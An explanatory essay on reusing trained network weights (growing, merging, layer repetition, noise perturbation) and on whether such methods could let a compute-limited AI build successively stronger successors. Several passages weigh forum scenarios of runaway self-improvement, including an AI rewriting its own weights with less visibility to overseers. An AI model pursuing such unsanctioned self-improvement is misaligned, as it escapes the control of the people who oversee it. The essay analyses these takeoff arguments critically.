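# Improving a neural network by growing, merging or editing its existing weights

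## Trained weights, what they cost, and the ways to reuse them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training starts from random values and adjusts them in many small steps until the network's outputs are close to what its builders want. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT have billions or trillions of weights. Pretraining, the first long training run, in which the model learns to predict text, is usually the most expensive step in making a language model. Anyone with a saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint) can then enlarge it, combine it with another, or change individual weights. These operations can cost far less than pretraining, but how much they achieve is disputed.

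### Layers, width and depth

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies both inputs by weights of its own, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Six weights do this work, and a grid with three rows and two columns, a weight matrix, holds them. Three more weights combine the hidden units into the output:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

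For the inputs 2 and 1, the hidden units are 2, 1 and 1, and the output is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Changing the last weight from −1 to 1 makes the output 5 for the same inputs, and changing what a network of any size does works the same way.

Each matrix, together with the step that follows it, is a layer. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. The number of weights grows in proportion to depth and with the square of width. For example, a second hidden layer of three units would add a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine weights. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would turn that matrix into a 6 × 6 one, which has 36.

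Language models stack a more elaborate unit, the transformer block. The model splits text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. In each block, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and the feed-forward part, a small network much like the one above, processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the list instead of overwriting it, so a block that adds little leaves the list nearly unchanged.

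Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a handy count for a standard transformer: about 12 × depth × width² weights, leaving aside the table that turns tokens into lists. Of the twelve, four belong to attention and eight to the feed-forward part. A model with 32 blocks and a width of 4,096 therefore has some 6.4 billion weights, roughly the size people mean by "a 7-billion-parameter model". Shape turns out to matter less than one might expect. In their tests a model with 6 very wide blocks came within 3% of the loss of a 48-block model of similar size. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.)

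In a dense model, every weight acts on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a block contains many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more weights while keeping the computation per token modest. NVIDIA gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion act on any one token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion weights, with 104 billion active and each token routed to 16 of 896 experts.

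### What pretraining costs

The tiny network also shows where the expense comes from. Running it once takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so 18 operations for nine weights. The usual unit for such work is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which means a single arithmetic step. Training must then work backwards from the error to find out how much each weight contributed to it, and this backward pass takes about twice the work of the forward one. Two plus four makes six, and hence the rule that Kaplan and colleagues use:

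$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

The rule omits the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. That part was small for their models, which read 1,024 tokens at a time. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting the results of large training runs, keeps the factor of six and restores a term for length.

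The number of tokens is the other half of the bill. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split between size and data for a fixed amount of compute (computing work). Their answer comes to about 20 tokens per weight: 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights, 205 billion for one with 10 billion. A dense model with 7 billion weights thus needs about 140 billion tokens, and

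$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

At NVIDIA's reported record pretraining speed of 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip, one chip would need about 41 days to do this much computation. That speed is a vendor's best case on its newest hardware, and real runs have been much slower. *Scaling Smart* (Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites about 72,000 chip-hours for a 12-billion-parameter model, or about eight years on a single chip.

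Because the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights, training compute grows with the square of model size. At the same 20 tokens per weight, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an older model that had used about the same compute on four times as many weights and 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. They had only this one pair of runs to compare at that scale, but the result suggests that making a network bigger helps little until the extra weights have been trained.

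Twenty tokens per weight is a guideline for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute. Developers often use many more, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule counts only the active weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's current series, describes a larger model with 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Its pretraining compute works out at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1,650 times that of the 7-billion example. Counting all 1.6 trillion weights would overstate the compute by a factor of 33.

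Compute figures for the largest training runs are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks computing use in AI, names Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 85,000 times the worked example. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Many developers disclose too little for a direct calculation, and a newer model may well have used more than Grok 4. For some models Epoch AI has to infer the compute from test scores, and when it tried this on models whose compute it did know, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figures also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its whole development, including experiments, probably took more.

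Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by a company that builds coding models, reports matching the base model of DeepSeek's larger V4 with around 50 times fewer FLOP, for about half a million dollars. The comparison uses loss on the company's own test sets. An outside firm confirmed the rival models' scores, but the post doesn't report that it confirmed Magic's. If the claim holds up, pretraining costs would fall, and training from scratch would become a much stronger competitor to every method of reusing weights, since reuse mainly saves the cost of pretraining.

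### Fine-tuning, and four ways to reuse weights without it

The usual way to build on a pretrained model is fine-tuning, a shorter training run that adapts it to a task or a behaviour. By the same rule, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of worked examples takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 1,400 times less than pretraining it. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, takes more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per weight to generate each token, 2 more to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and the usual 6 to train on it. The total is 10, compared with 6 for pretraining, so reinforcement learning takes little compute only when it uses few tokens.

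For V4, DeepSeek fine-tunes a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. It then does another training run, in which a single model learns to match the predictions of all the specialists.

Merging computes one model's weights from those of several others, for instance by averaging them, and needs no training run or backward passes. Growing does need them, because it fills a larger network with the weights of a smaller trained one and then trains the larger network further, in the hope of a shorter run than a random start would require. Other methods work on a single network, repeating some of its layers or adding small random noise to its weights and keeping whichever variant scores better. Direct editing is the most targeted method. It uses a formula to change chosen weights so that, for example, the model gives a new answer to one factual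 question.

Except for growing, these methods shift most of the compute from training to testing. Testing needs only forward passes, which take 2 FLOP per weight per token. Scoring one variant of the 7-billion-weight model on a million tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so pretraining the model once takes as much compute as about 420,000 such trials. This is a large part of why people find the idea attractive.

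Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) note in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* that production pipelines still rarely use growth, despite a good deal of research on it. They attribute this to awkward implementation, a lack of guidance on how far a given checkpoint can be grown, and the need to retune training settings at the new size.

### The question, and four tests for "stronger"

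Could an AI system with far less compute than a leading laboratory improve itself by using these methods to make successors, meaning models more capable than their parents across many tasks? Papers on reusing weights report many gains, and most are real in the sense that some score went up. Four questions distinguish the gains that would amount to a successor model from the rest.

1. Is the gain broad, or does it belong to one task? Chinchilla is a fair picture of a broad gain: it beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four. Magic's headline factor of 50, by contrast, averages over something quite uneven. Against the same DeepSeek model the advantage runs from about 21 times on mathematics papers to 127 times on worked solutions to maths problems.

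2. Does the gain survive fresh tests? Test questions leak into training text, and Hoffmann and colleagues themselves warned that some of Chinchilla's lead on language-modelling benchmarks might come from this, since it had seen four times as much data. Methods that try many variants and keep the best have a further problem, because the winner may only fit the quirks of the test that picked it. A fresh test takes some effort. Magic used private code and recent, little-cited research papers for its comparisons, and threw out any document that shared a stretch of 96 characters with its training data.

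3. Does the method need other people's trained models? Samragh and colleagues, who work at Apple, grew language models from smaller ones that they had simply downloaded. One of these, with about a billion weights, had already been through 2.4 trillion tokens. By the rule of six that is about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the cost of the 7-billion example. The team then trained the enlarged network, with 2.9 billion weights, on 250 billion tokens, for about 4.4 × 10²¹. So the free download embodied over three times as much compute as the run it was supposed to shorten. The saving is perfectly good for whoever downloads the file, but it depends on what others have chosen to release, and an AI that already matched the best open-weight model would have nothing better to download.

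4. Can it be repeated? A successor is only interesting as a step if the same method works on it again. Mallik and colleagues find that doubling a network's size is the most reliable form of growth, and that beyond some ratio a random start does just as well. One could of course double twice. But each doubling quadruples the cost of training at 20 tokens per weight, so even if growth halved the bill every time, the training run for the twice-doubled network would still cost eight times as much as the original's did.

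## Three positions on whether reused weights make successors cheap

People who disagree about reused weights mostly accept each other's test scores, but they disagree about where the gains come from and therefore how large the gains could become. Most of what they have written takes one of three positions. On the hidden-capacity view, a trained network has much more ability than it normally shows, and operations on its weights that take little compute can draw that ability out. On the recombination view, the same operations only rearrange what the parent models could already do. On the discount view, reuse reduces the compute needed to train a larger model, but most of that compute is still required.

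Few people hold any of these positions without qualification, and some of the best evidence for one position comes from researchers who favour another. People who develop merging and growth methods claim that the methods produce better models or need less compute. Other people, mostly on forums, make the stronger claim that an AI could use such methods to produce a rapid series of successors.

### Hidden capacity

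In *Assembly of Experts* (2025), Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues at TNG, a German technology consultancy, put the compute for pretraining at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per weight, which they call "extremely expensive" and which to them "seems inefficient". By the rule of six, training FLOP divided by the number of weights equals 6 × tokens, so a dense model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens uses about 10¹³ FLOP per weight. Averaging two finished models takes only two multiplications and one addition per weight. TNG merged two DeepSeek models with 671 billion weights each into "Chimera", which, without further training, came close to the stronger reasoner of the two in TNG's own tests while writing shorter answers.

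Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, make a similar argument in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. They say that their automated search for good merges "challenges the conventional paradigm of expensive model development". Researchers who search for new network designs normally have to train every candidate before they can score it. A candidate assembled from trained parts can be scored immediately, so a search can test a great many of them. The developers of DARE, another merging method, went further, claiming that language models can "acquire new capabilities" from related models "without retraining or GPUs" (quoted in Wolfe, *Model Merging*).

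In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) repeatedly add small random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model and find that a fair share of the noisy copies beat the original on any given task. The share grows with the size of the model. They conclude that pretraining produces a neighbourhood of models that already includes specialists in many tasks, and that "post-training becomes easy once you have a strong pretrained representation". (Post-training covers everything done to a model after pretraining, including fine-tuning.) If they are right, improvement gets easier as models get better, which would help an AI improve itself. They also note that a copy that does better on one task tends to do worse on others, and that part of the gain comes from better formatting of answers.

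Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) make the most developed argument in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They find that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, the lists of numbers passed from block to block, in nearly the same direction whatever the input. So they train a single fixed shift for each layer, which raises scores about as much as a standard lightweight form of fine-tuning does. Because the shifts are the same for every question, whatever makes one answer differ from another must come from the original weights, which are unchanged. They state this as the principle that "the base model already contains the capacity needed for task-specific expertise".

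I would not be comfortable resting too much on this.

Fine-tuning's effect includes a fixed shift, which is the same for every input, and a part that varies with the input. The fixed shift explains less of the gain when the task follows an arbitrary rule that the base model can't have met in pretraining, such as a made-up letter cipher. On ordinary tasks, either part alone produces most of the gain, so the fixed shift is sufficient but not necessary. Finding the shift still takes training on examples. If fine-tuning only brings out ability that the model gained in pretraining, the substitutes that take less compute presumably do the same, and they stop working when there is no such ability left to bring out.

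Other evidence for slack in trained networks is more anecdotal. Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, describes taking first place on a public leaderboard of open-weight models by running seven middle layers of a 72-billion-weight model twice, without changing any weights. In his announcement of the result, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (posted as dnhkng, 2026), he infers that pretraining "carves out discrete functional circuits", groups of layers that work only as a whole. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, also report gains from repeating layers, though the first attention layers rather than the middle ones. Interconnects' *Model merging* gives a more modest explanation of the slack, that the biggest models are "hardly trained to completion" and averaging several checkpoints may make up for some of the missing training.

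None of these methods needs an AI that understands its own weights, but some forum writers imagine one. They use "foom" to mean an AI's rapid, runaway self-improvement. A reply to *FOOM seems unlikely in the current LLM training paradigm*, a GPT-4-era post on the discussion site LessWrong, states the hidden-capacity view in its most alarming form. The commenter suggests that perhaps people train new models from scratch only because they "don't have the brainpower to understand how the weights in these LLMs work". A more capable model might understand them. It could then rewrite its own weights, or another model's, and use the improved version to repeat the process.

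Someone objected that such a model would have "solved interpretability", the problem of working out what the numbers inside a network do, and that this would take many expensive experiments. The reply was that OpenAI already planned to set aside a fifth of its chips for AI-run alignment research, which could include those experiments. That is reasonable for an AI inside a large laboratory, but it doesn't help a compute-limited AI, since an AI with a fifth of OpenAI's chips has little need for methods that save compute. A better reply in the same thread treats the training of a new model as "a one-time cost rather than a permanent slowdown". An AI that could pay for one full training run might design a successor whose weights are easier to improve. This argument doesn't require today's networks to be editable, but it does require someone to pay for that run.

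### Recombination

Merging two models adds little new information. With one mixing proportion for all the weights, every possible child lies on the straight line between the parents, and that one number determines which child results. Chimera's files hold 91,991 blocks of weights, so even a different proportion for each block would mean only about one choice for every 7 million weights. The parents would supply everything else. Klagges and colleagues write that merged models "retain or recombine desirable traits". A child might still do something new, because a network with averaged weights doesn't behave like an average of its parents, and two skills combined in one model can be more useful together than either is alone.

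Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested whether merging can produce a better general model from whatever fine-tuned versions people happen to have published. Of six methods, only the oldest and simplest, which adds up task vectors (each fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's), reliably beat the base model, and its gains were "generally less than 1%" on average. They had in mind a loop in which a merge that improved the base model would become the starting point for the next round of specialised models, but a 1% gain would improve that starting point very little. Still, their best merges outscored all the models that went into them, which they take as a sign that fine-tuned models hold complementary knowledge that current methods extract poorly.

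Neural thickets have been re-tested in a similar way. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then got most of them again without changing any weights. Instead, they added a fixed random bonus or penalty to the score the model gives each possible next token. Different random biases produce different answers, so they kept the biases that did well on a small validation set and took a vote among the resulting answers. They conclude that a special structure near the pretrained weights "is not required to obtain the observed gains", while allowing that such structure may exist. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to build successors by adding random noise to weights. Voting improves the answers but leaves the weights unchanged, and each question takes many times more compute to answer.

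A third complaint is that the evidence is narrow. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a follow-up to Ng's layer repetition, reports a gain from repeating five middle layers, but calls the finding correlational because it comes from one model on part of one benchmark. Gan and Isola's specialists are similarly narrow, since they are better at one thing and worse at others.

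The claim that gains break down when someone repeats the operation has the weakest evidence. Ng found that repeating too many layers made his model worse, and Akiba and colleagues found in early trials that repeated or shuffled sequences of layers could hurt performance. Both results concern overdoing a single operation, so they don't show what happens when someone applies the operation, tests the result properly and starts again from the best model.

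Forum writers who doubt a fast takeoff rely on different arguments, mostly about training. *FOOM seems unlikely in the current LLM training paradigm* argues that a model able to improve its own architecture would still have to go through pretraining again. That takes a long time, and other people would probably notice, so many generations in a day look unlikely. The argument assumes that new models need a training run from scratch, and the post allows that there may be routes to foom without one. Reusing weights is the obvious candidate. If it did produce successors, it would remove the delay and much of the visibility.

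*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argues that a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing learns to imitate human writers very well but has no examples of anything smarter to imitate, so progress past that point is likely to be slow and to scale badly. By this argument, the hidden capacity in reused weights is human capacity, spread over more subjects than any one person knows. The argument seems weaker now than it did for GPT-4, because a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning has also learned from its own successful attempts, whether or not a person ever wrote anything similar.

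The neatest objection is that the argument for a leap is circular. *what are the arguments for against foom* grants that a model which could alter its own units and expect improvements would be a different matter, but guesses that any such model would already be "basically superintelligence". If so, a model would have to be superintelligent before it had the ability that is supposed to make it superintelligent. On the evidence above, I think this objection works against deliberate rewriting but does little against blind search.

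Gan and Isola's method of adding noise to copies of a network requires no understanding of how the network works, only a way to tell which copies are better. This is why the dispute over what the noise does is important.

### A discount on training

Growing a network is the only kind of reuse that everyone expects to need a training run, and its advocates make the most modest claims. Mallik and colleagues find that starting from a smaller model helps most when the training run that follows is short (at most 20 tokens per weight), and that the advantage fades as the run gets longer. Developers often train well past that point, so growing may help least in the runs where they most want it to, although the largest language models in the study had only 1.2 billion weights.

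At 20 training tokens per weight, each doubling of a model's size quadruples the compute needed to train it. For the doubled model to need no more compute than the original did, growth would have to save 75% of the compute, and 94% for a second doubling. A fixed percentage saving would still be valuable to a company that meant to train the larger model anyway, but it wouldn't let a compute-limited AI train a series of ever larger successors with the same compute for each.

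The savings also depend on someone else having already paid to train the starting model. Mallik and colleagues assume that this model is a free download whose history is unknown, which is realistic for most people who would use their method. Merging depends on earlier training too. Klagges and colleagues want to make better use of "the huge investments made into pretrained models", and Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks they recombine "had already consumed considerable resources to train". This is not a drawback for a firm that wants a good Japanese-speaking model that can also do mathematics, but it is a severe one for an AI that already matches the best open-weight models.

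Analysts of AI takeoff have asked how much the need for retraining matters when the AI has a large budget. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), a rough research note that considers a world where AI has fully automated AI research, concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration without preventing it, and would probably stretch it beyond ten months if training runs still took about three. The note adds that large enough improvements made after pretraining could allow a very fast takeoff with no retraining, which leaves room for the hidden-capacity view. Commenters under the LessWrong post suggest that an AI doing research tens of times faster than people might find much cheaper ways to train, so that starting again from random weights would be less of an obstacle. Magic's claimed fiftyfold saving, if it holds up, would be a small step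 of that kind by human researchers.

### The disputed questions

A network enlarged from a smaller one usually starts ahead of one with random weights, but researchers disagree about whether it stays ahead. Any figure for the compute saved should be reported with the ratio of the two sizes and the length of the run, and the settings for the comparison run from random weights should be tuned with equal care. If an AI had to train the small model itself, the figure must also include that compute.

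The disagreement over whether merging creates new abilities is partly about what "new" means. The DARE claim is about abilities that are new to the model receiving them but that another model already had. Klagges and colleagues report that written-out reasoning appears quite suddenly in the merged model once one parent's share passes about half, but that parent already wrote out its reasoning. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats whether merged models have capabilities that "transcend their constituent specializations" as a separate question to test. It also notes that the usual test suites combine the tasks the parents were trained for. Such suites can measure how much of each parent's ability the merged model keeps, but showing an ability that none of the parents had would require it to succeed on tasks where they all fail.

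Gan and Isola agree with Dufour and colleagues about most of the scores, but they disagree about whether changes made without gradients, such as random noise or repeated layers, improve the model or only its answers. One useful check is to have a single altered model answer each question once, without voting, on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Gan and Isola report decent results from a single copy on some tasks. For others they need a group, and they suggest training one model to imitate the group, so the method would again involve training.

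Existing editing formulas were built to change particular facts. The forum scenario needs them to add skills, which is much harder, and it is unclear whether they can. Gröger and colleagues' experiment with arbitrary lookup tables suggests where the limit may be. Training had to supply the table, but the base model could already use one. If skills in general are like the ability to use a table, editing could add to a model's knowledge without improving its reasoning.

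Gan and Isola's finding that larger models have more good copies nearby is suggestive evidence for the hidden-capacity view that gains accumulate. But those models owed their advantage to more pretraining compute, so the result doesn't show whether a model improved by noise has more good copies nearby than the model it came from. Under the recombination view, it should not. Settling this requires several consecutive rounds, each starting from the previous winner, with tests that nobody used for selection.

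The last question is what a developer can do with only a few chips. If good weights only need to be found, a few chips can do a lot, because merging and testing models takes so little compute. If good weights need to be trained, a few chips can produce a slightly better specialist built on someone else's model. Forethought's estimates don't help much here, because they start with an AI that has just finished a 10²⁹ FLOP training run, about 200 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

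## Making a trained network larger

Estimates of how much compute growing a network saves differ partly because some studies add layers while others widen existing ones, and because only some count the compute used to train the small model.

### Copying a unit and inserting a layer

Researchers have been growing neural networks since about 1990. The early methods added units with random weights, so the network got worse after each enlargement and needed more training to recover. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) avoided this setback with one rule for widening a layer and another for inserting a new one. Both rules preserve the network's function, meaning the enlarged network at first gives the same output as the small one for every input.

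Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, in which each hidden unit again replaces a negative total with zero:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

For the inputs 2 and 1, the hidden units are 2 and 3, and the output is 2 + 12 = 14. To widen the hidden layer, Net2Net copies a unit, say the second one. The new third unit gets the same incoming weights, 1 and 1, so its value is also 3. If it kept the outgoing weight of 4 as well, it would add another 12 to the output. Net2Net therefore halves that weight and gives 2 to each copy:

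$$W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2'=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The output is now 2 + 6 + 6 = 14. The two copies have the same value for any input, so the small and wide networks always give the same output. In general, if the new layer contains *c* copies of a unit, each copy gets all of the unit's incoming weights and 1/*c* of each outgoing weight. Chen and colleagues pick the units to copy at random and usually widen many layers at once.

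The rule for depth inserts a layer whose weight matrix is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

When a layer that copies its inputs is added after the original hidden layer, the values 2 and 3 pass through unchanged. The new layer also replaces negative totals with zero, but this has no effect because the layer before it has already removed them, so the output is still 14. This only works if applying the activation function twice has the same effect as applying it once. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve that many older networks used, does not meet this condition.

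Copied units stay identical during training. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error, and identical copies have identical effects, so they get the same adjustment at every step. The widened network therefore has nine weights but can do no more than it could with six. Chen and colleagues address this by adding a little random noise to the copies, which makes the match with the small network only approximate. The identity layer contains no duplicates and needs no noise.

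Chen and colleagues tested the rules on Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They first trained a narrow version with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers, then widened it to the standard size and continued training. The widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training steps, while the standard network needed about 5 million from a random start to match it. They concluded that a network's size determines how good it can get, and that starting from a smaller network does no harm.

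A saving of 2 million steps in 5 million is 40%, but this leaves out the compute used to train the narrow network. If that network also trained for 5 million steps, at roughly 30% of the compute per step, it used as much compute as 1.5 million steps of the full-sized one, and the saving would be 10%. Chen and colleagues had a good reason to ignore this, since they were thinking of researchers who try one design after another and already have the previous network. For someone who has to train the narrow network specially, its compute counts against the saving.

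They also used the rules to build networks larger than the standard Inception, and one of these set a new ImageNet record of 78.5%. They didn't have the time or computing budget to train the same designs from random weights, so it is unclear how much growing the networks contributed to the result.

### Growing a language model

A transformer block adds its result to each token's list of numbers, so a block whose output weights are all zero leaves the list unchanged and acts as an identity layer. A simpler way to add depth is to copy trained blocks. The most direct version, stacking, puts whole copies of the small model on top of one another. Four copies of a six-layer model, for example, make a 24-layer model, and further training then changes each copy separately. (A later section covers repeating layers without further training.) Stacking doesn't preserve the small model's function, because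 the second copy receives lists that the first copy has already processed.

In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on Gopher, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues placed each copied layer next to its original. When every layer is copied, the order becomes layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on. To go from five layers to seven, their formula duplicates only two layers, spread through the network.

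Widening a transformer is more awkward. A wider model has a longer list of numbers for each token, so every matrix that reads or writes the list changes shape. Attention consists of several parallel heads, each of which independently selects which earlier tokens to draw on. The usual approach copies complete heads and divides only the weights that carry a head's result back to the list. It doesn't rescale the weights that select the tokens, because that would change the selection. Normalisation steps, which keep the numbers in a list to a standard size, need their own rules. Each new architecture therefore needs a fair amount of fiddly code.

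HyperCloning, the method of Samragh and colleagues at Apple, fills the larger network's matrices with repeated tiles of the small network's matrices and rescales them so that the two networks' outputs match. The match is exact only if the new width is a whole multiple of the old one. When Mallik and colleagues used it to go from a width of 512 to 1,280, a factor of 2.5, they had to fill the last part with half a tile.

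LEMON, short for "lossless model expansion", addresses the problem of identical copies by adding an adjustable parameter to the split. In the two-unit example, the outgoing weight of 4 could become 1 and 3, instead of Net2Net's 2 and 2. The output is still 14, but the copies now affect the error differently, so ordinary gradient training changes them by different amounts.

LiGO, a method from 2023, learns how to enlarge a model. It treats each weight of the large model as a weighted sum of the small model's weights, and uses a few training steps to find good proportions for these sums. A full table of proportions would need 4.4 × 10¹⁷ entries to grow a model from 400 million weights to 1.1 billion, so LiGO builds the table as a product of much smaller matrices. This limits the sizes it can grow to.

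Upcycling also makes a trained network larger, by converting a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model. It replaces each feed-forward network with several identical copies, called experts, and the only new part is a router that chooses which experts process each token. Because the experts start out identical, the new model initially behaves like the old one whichever experts the router chooses, provided that the shares it gives them add up to one. The experts then become different during training because they see different tokens.

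Kaplan and colleagues count eight of every twelve weights in a block as feed-forward. Replacing the feed-forward part with eight experts of the same size turns those twelve weights into 4 + 64 = 68, which takes a 7-billion-weight model to about 40 billion. If each token goes to two experts, 20 of the 68 are active, and training takes about 1.7 times as much computation per token as before. But each expert sees only about a quarter of the tokens, and the extra weights are useful only once the experts have learned different things. Rae and colleagues named mixtures of experts as one of the more promising directions for more efficient training, after their growth experiments gave mixed results. The later comparisons of growth methods used dense models, so the savings they found may not carry over to mixtures of experts.

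### Depth against width

Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic comparison in *Stacking Your Transformers*. They sorted the existing methods by whether the new weights start as copies of trained ones, a learned linear map of them, zeros, or random numbers, and tried each option for both depth and width. Every test grew a model from 400 million weights to 1.1 billion, or to about four times as many weights if one leaves out the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers.

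The small model first trained on 10 billion tokens, and the large model grown from it then trained on 97.5 billion. The comparison model, which started from random weights, trained on 100 billion. Total compute was equal because 10 billion tokens at a quarter of the size take as much compute as 2.5 billion at full size. The figures give the speed-up relative to the random start, and a negative number means that growth was slower.

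| How the new weights start | More layers | Wider layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of trained weights | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned linear map | 48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zeros | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random | −25.7% | −13.8% |

Adding layers worked in three of the four cases, and widening worked in none. Plain copying did as well as the learned map, so it is unclear what LiGO's added complexity contributes for depth. Random weights did poorly, but Du and colleagues admit that the comparison may be partly unfair, because the method those weights represent adds new parts gradually and they added everything in one step.

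Du and colleagues then scaled stacking up to a 7-billion-weight model built from four copies of a quarter-depth one. It reached the loss of a conventional model trained on 300 billion tokens, using as much compute as training that model on 194 billion. They report this as a 54.6% speed-up, since 300 is 54.6% more than 194, which is a 35% saving in compute. That is a good result, though well short of the 75% that a doubled model would have to save to use no more compute than the original.

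The 35% also includes the cost of the small model, which is unusual, and the reason it makes so little difference is that the small model was barely trained. Its 10 billion tokens come to about six per weight, and their cost is roughly 1% of the large model's run. Du and colleagues tried small models with anything from zero to 50 billion tokens of training behind them. Stacking untrained copies did no better than an ordinary random start, so the benefit really does come from what the small model has learned. One billion tokens already produced a clear speed-up. They fitted a formula for the best amount of early training *d*, given the large model's weights *N* and the total compute *C*:

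$$\log_{10} d = 0.88\,\log_{10} N + \frac{163.27}{\log_{10} C} - 5.74$$

For 1.1 billion weights and 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula gives about 11 billion tokens. It is based on three model sizes of up to 3 billion weights, so it is only a rough guide for larger models. But it suggests that someone who plans to grow a model should stop training the small one early.

The older DeepMind experiments also favour depth, under a stricter standard. Rae and colleagues counted growth as a success only if the enlarged model, after training on the full 300 billion tokens, was at least as good as a model of the same size trained from a random start. A 417-million-weight model met this standard even when they more than tripled its size. Growth worked less well for larger models. A model of about 1.3 billion weights, grown to 4.7 billion mainly by widening, was ahead of the randomly started model for the first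 third of the run and then fell behind. A model grown from 3 billion weights to 7.1 billion, with 1.5 times the depth and 1.25 times the width, ended slightly worse than the one trained from a random start.

The exception was a model that DeepMind grew from 4.5 billion to 9 billion weights by copying every layer. It matched a 9-billion-weight model trained from a random start after just under 40% fewer training steps. That figure leaves out the training of the small model. If the small model had also trained on 300 billion tokens, as the rest of the Gopher family did, it would have used half the compute of a complete 9-billion-weight run. The two runs together would have used about 10% more compute than starting from scratch. Growth saved compute for DeepMind only if it already had the 4.5-billion-weight model or needed it for something else.

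Stacking everything in one go also beat growing in stages. Starting with six layers and doubling twice, with training in between, gave Du and colleagues an average test score 2.4 points lower than jumping straight to 24 layers. (Whether repeated growth can work at all is a question for a later section.)

### Why the grown model need not match the small one

Chen and colleagues argued for function preservation, in which the larger network initially computes the same function as the small one. They reasoned that training would then waste no time recovering lost performance, and that every improvement would be an improvement over the small network. They could also train all the weights at once, without freezing the old ones to protect them from the new. Most later methods for widening a network have preserved its function.

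Mallik and colleagues dropped it. Their recipe, shrink-zero-perturb, has three steps and is the same for every weight matrix in the model:

$$\theta_{\text{large}}=\lambda\,G(\theta_{\text{small}})+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here *G* places the small matrix in the corner of a larger one and fills the rest with zeros, λ shrinks the result, and ε is random noise added to every weight, old or new. λ is 0.4 and σ is 1/√width, which is about 0.03 for a width of 1,280.

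Applied to the two-unit network, with a third unit added, the first two steps give

$$W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0\\0.4&0.4\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2'=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the inputs 2 and 1, the hidden units are now 0.8, 1.2 and 0, and the output is 2.24, where the small network gave 14. The enlarged network's output is badly wrong even before the noise is added, but the network keeps the proportions that the small network learned, and training can restore the scale quickly.

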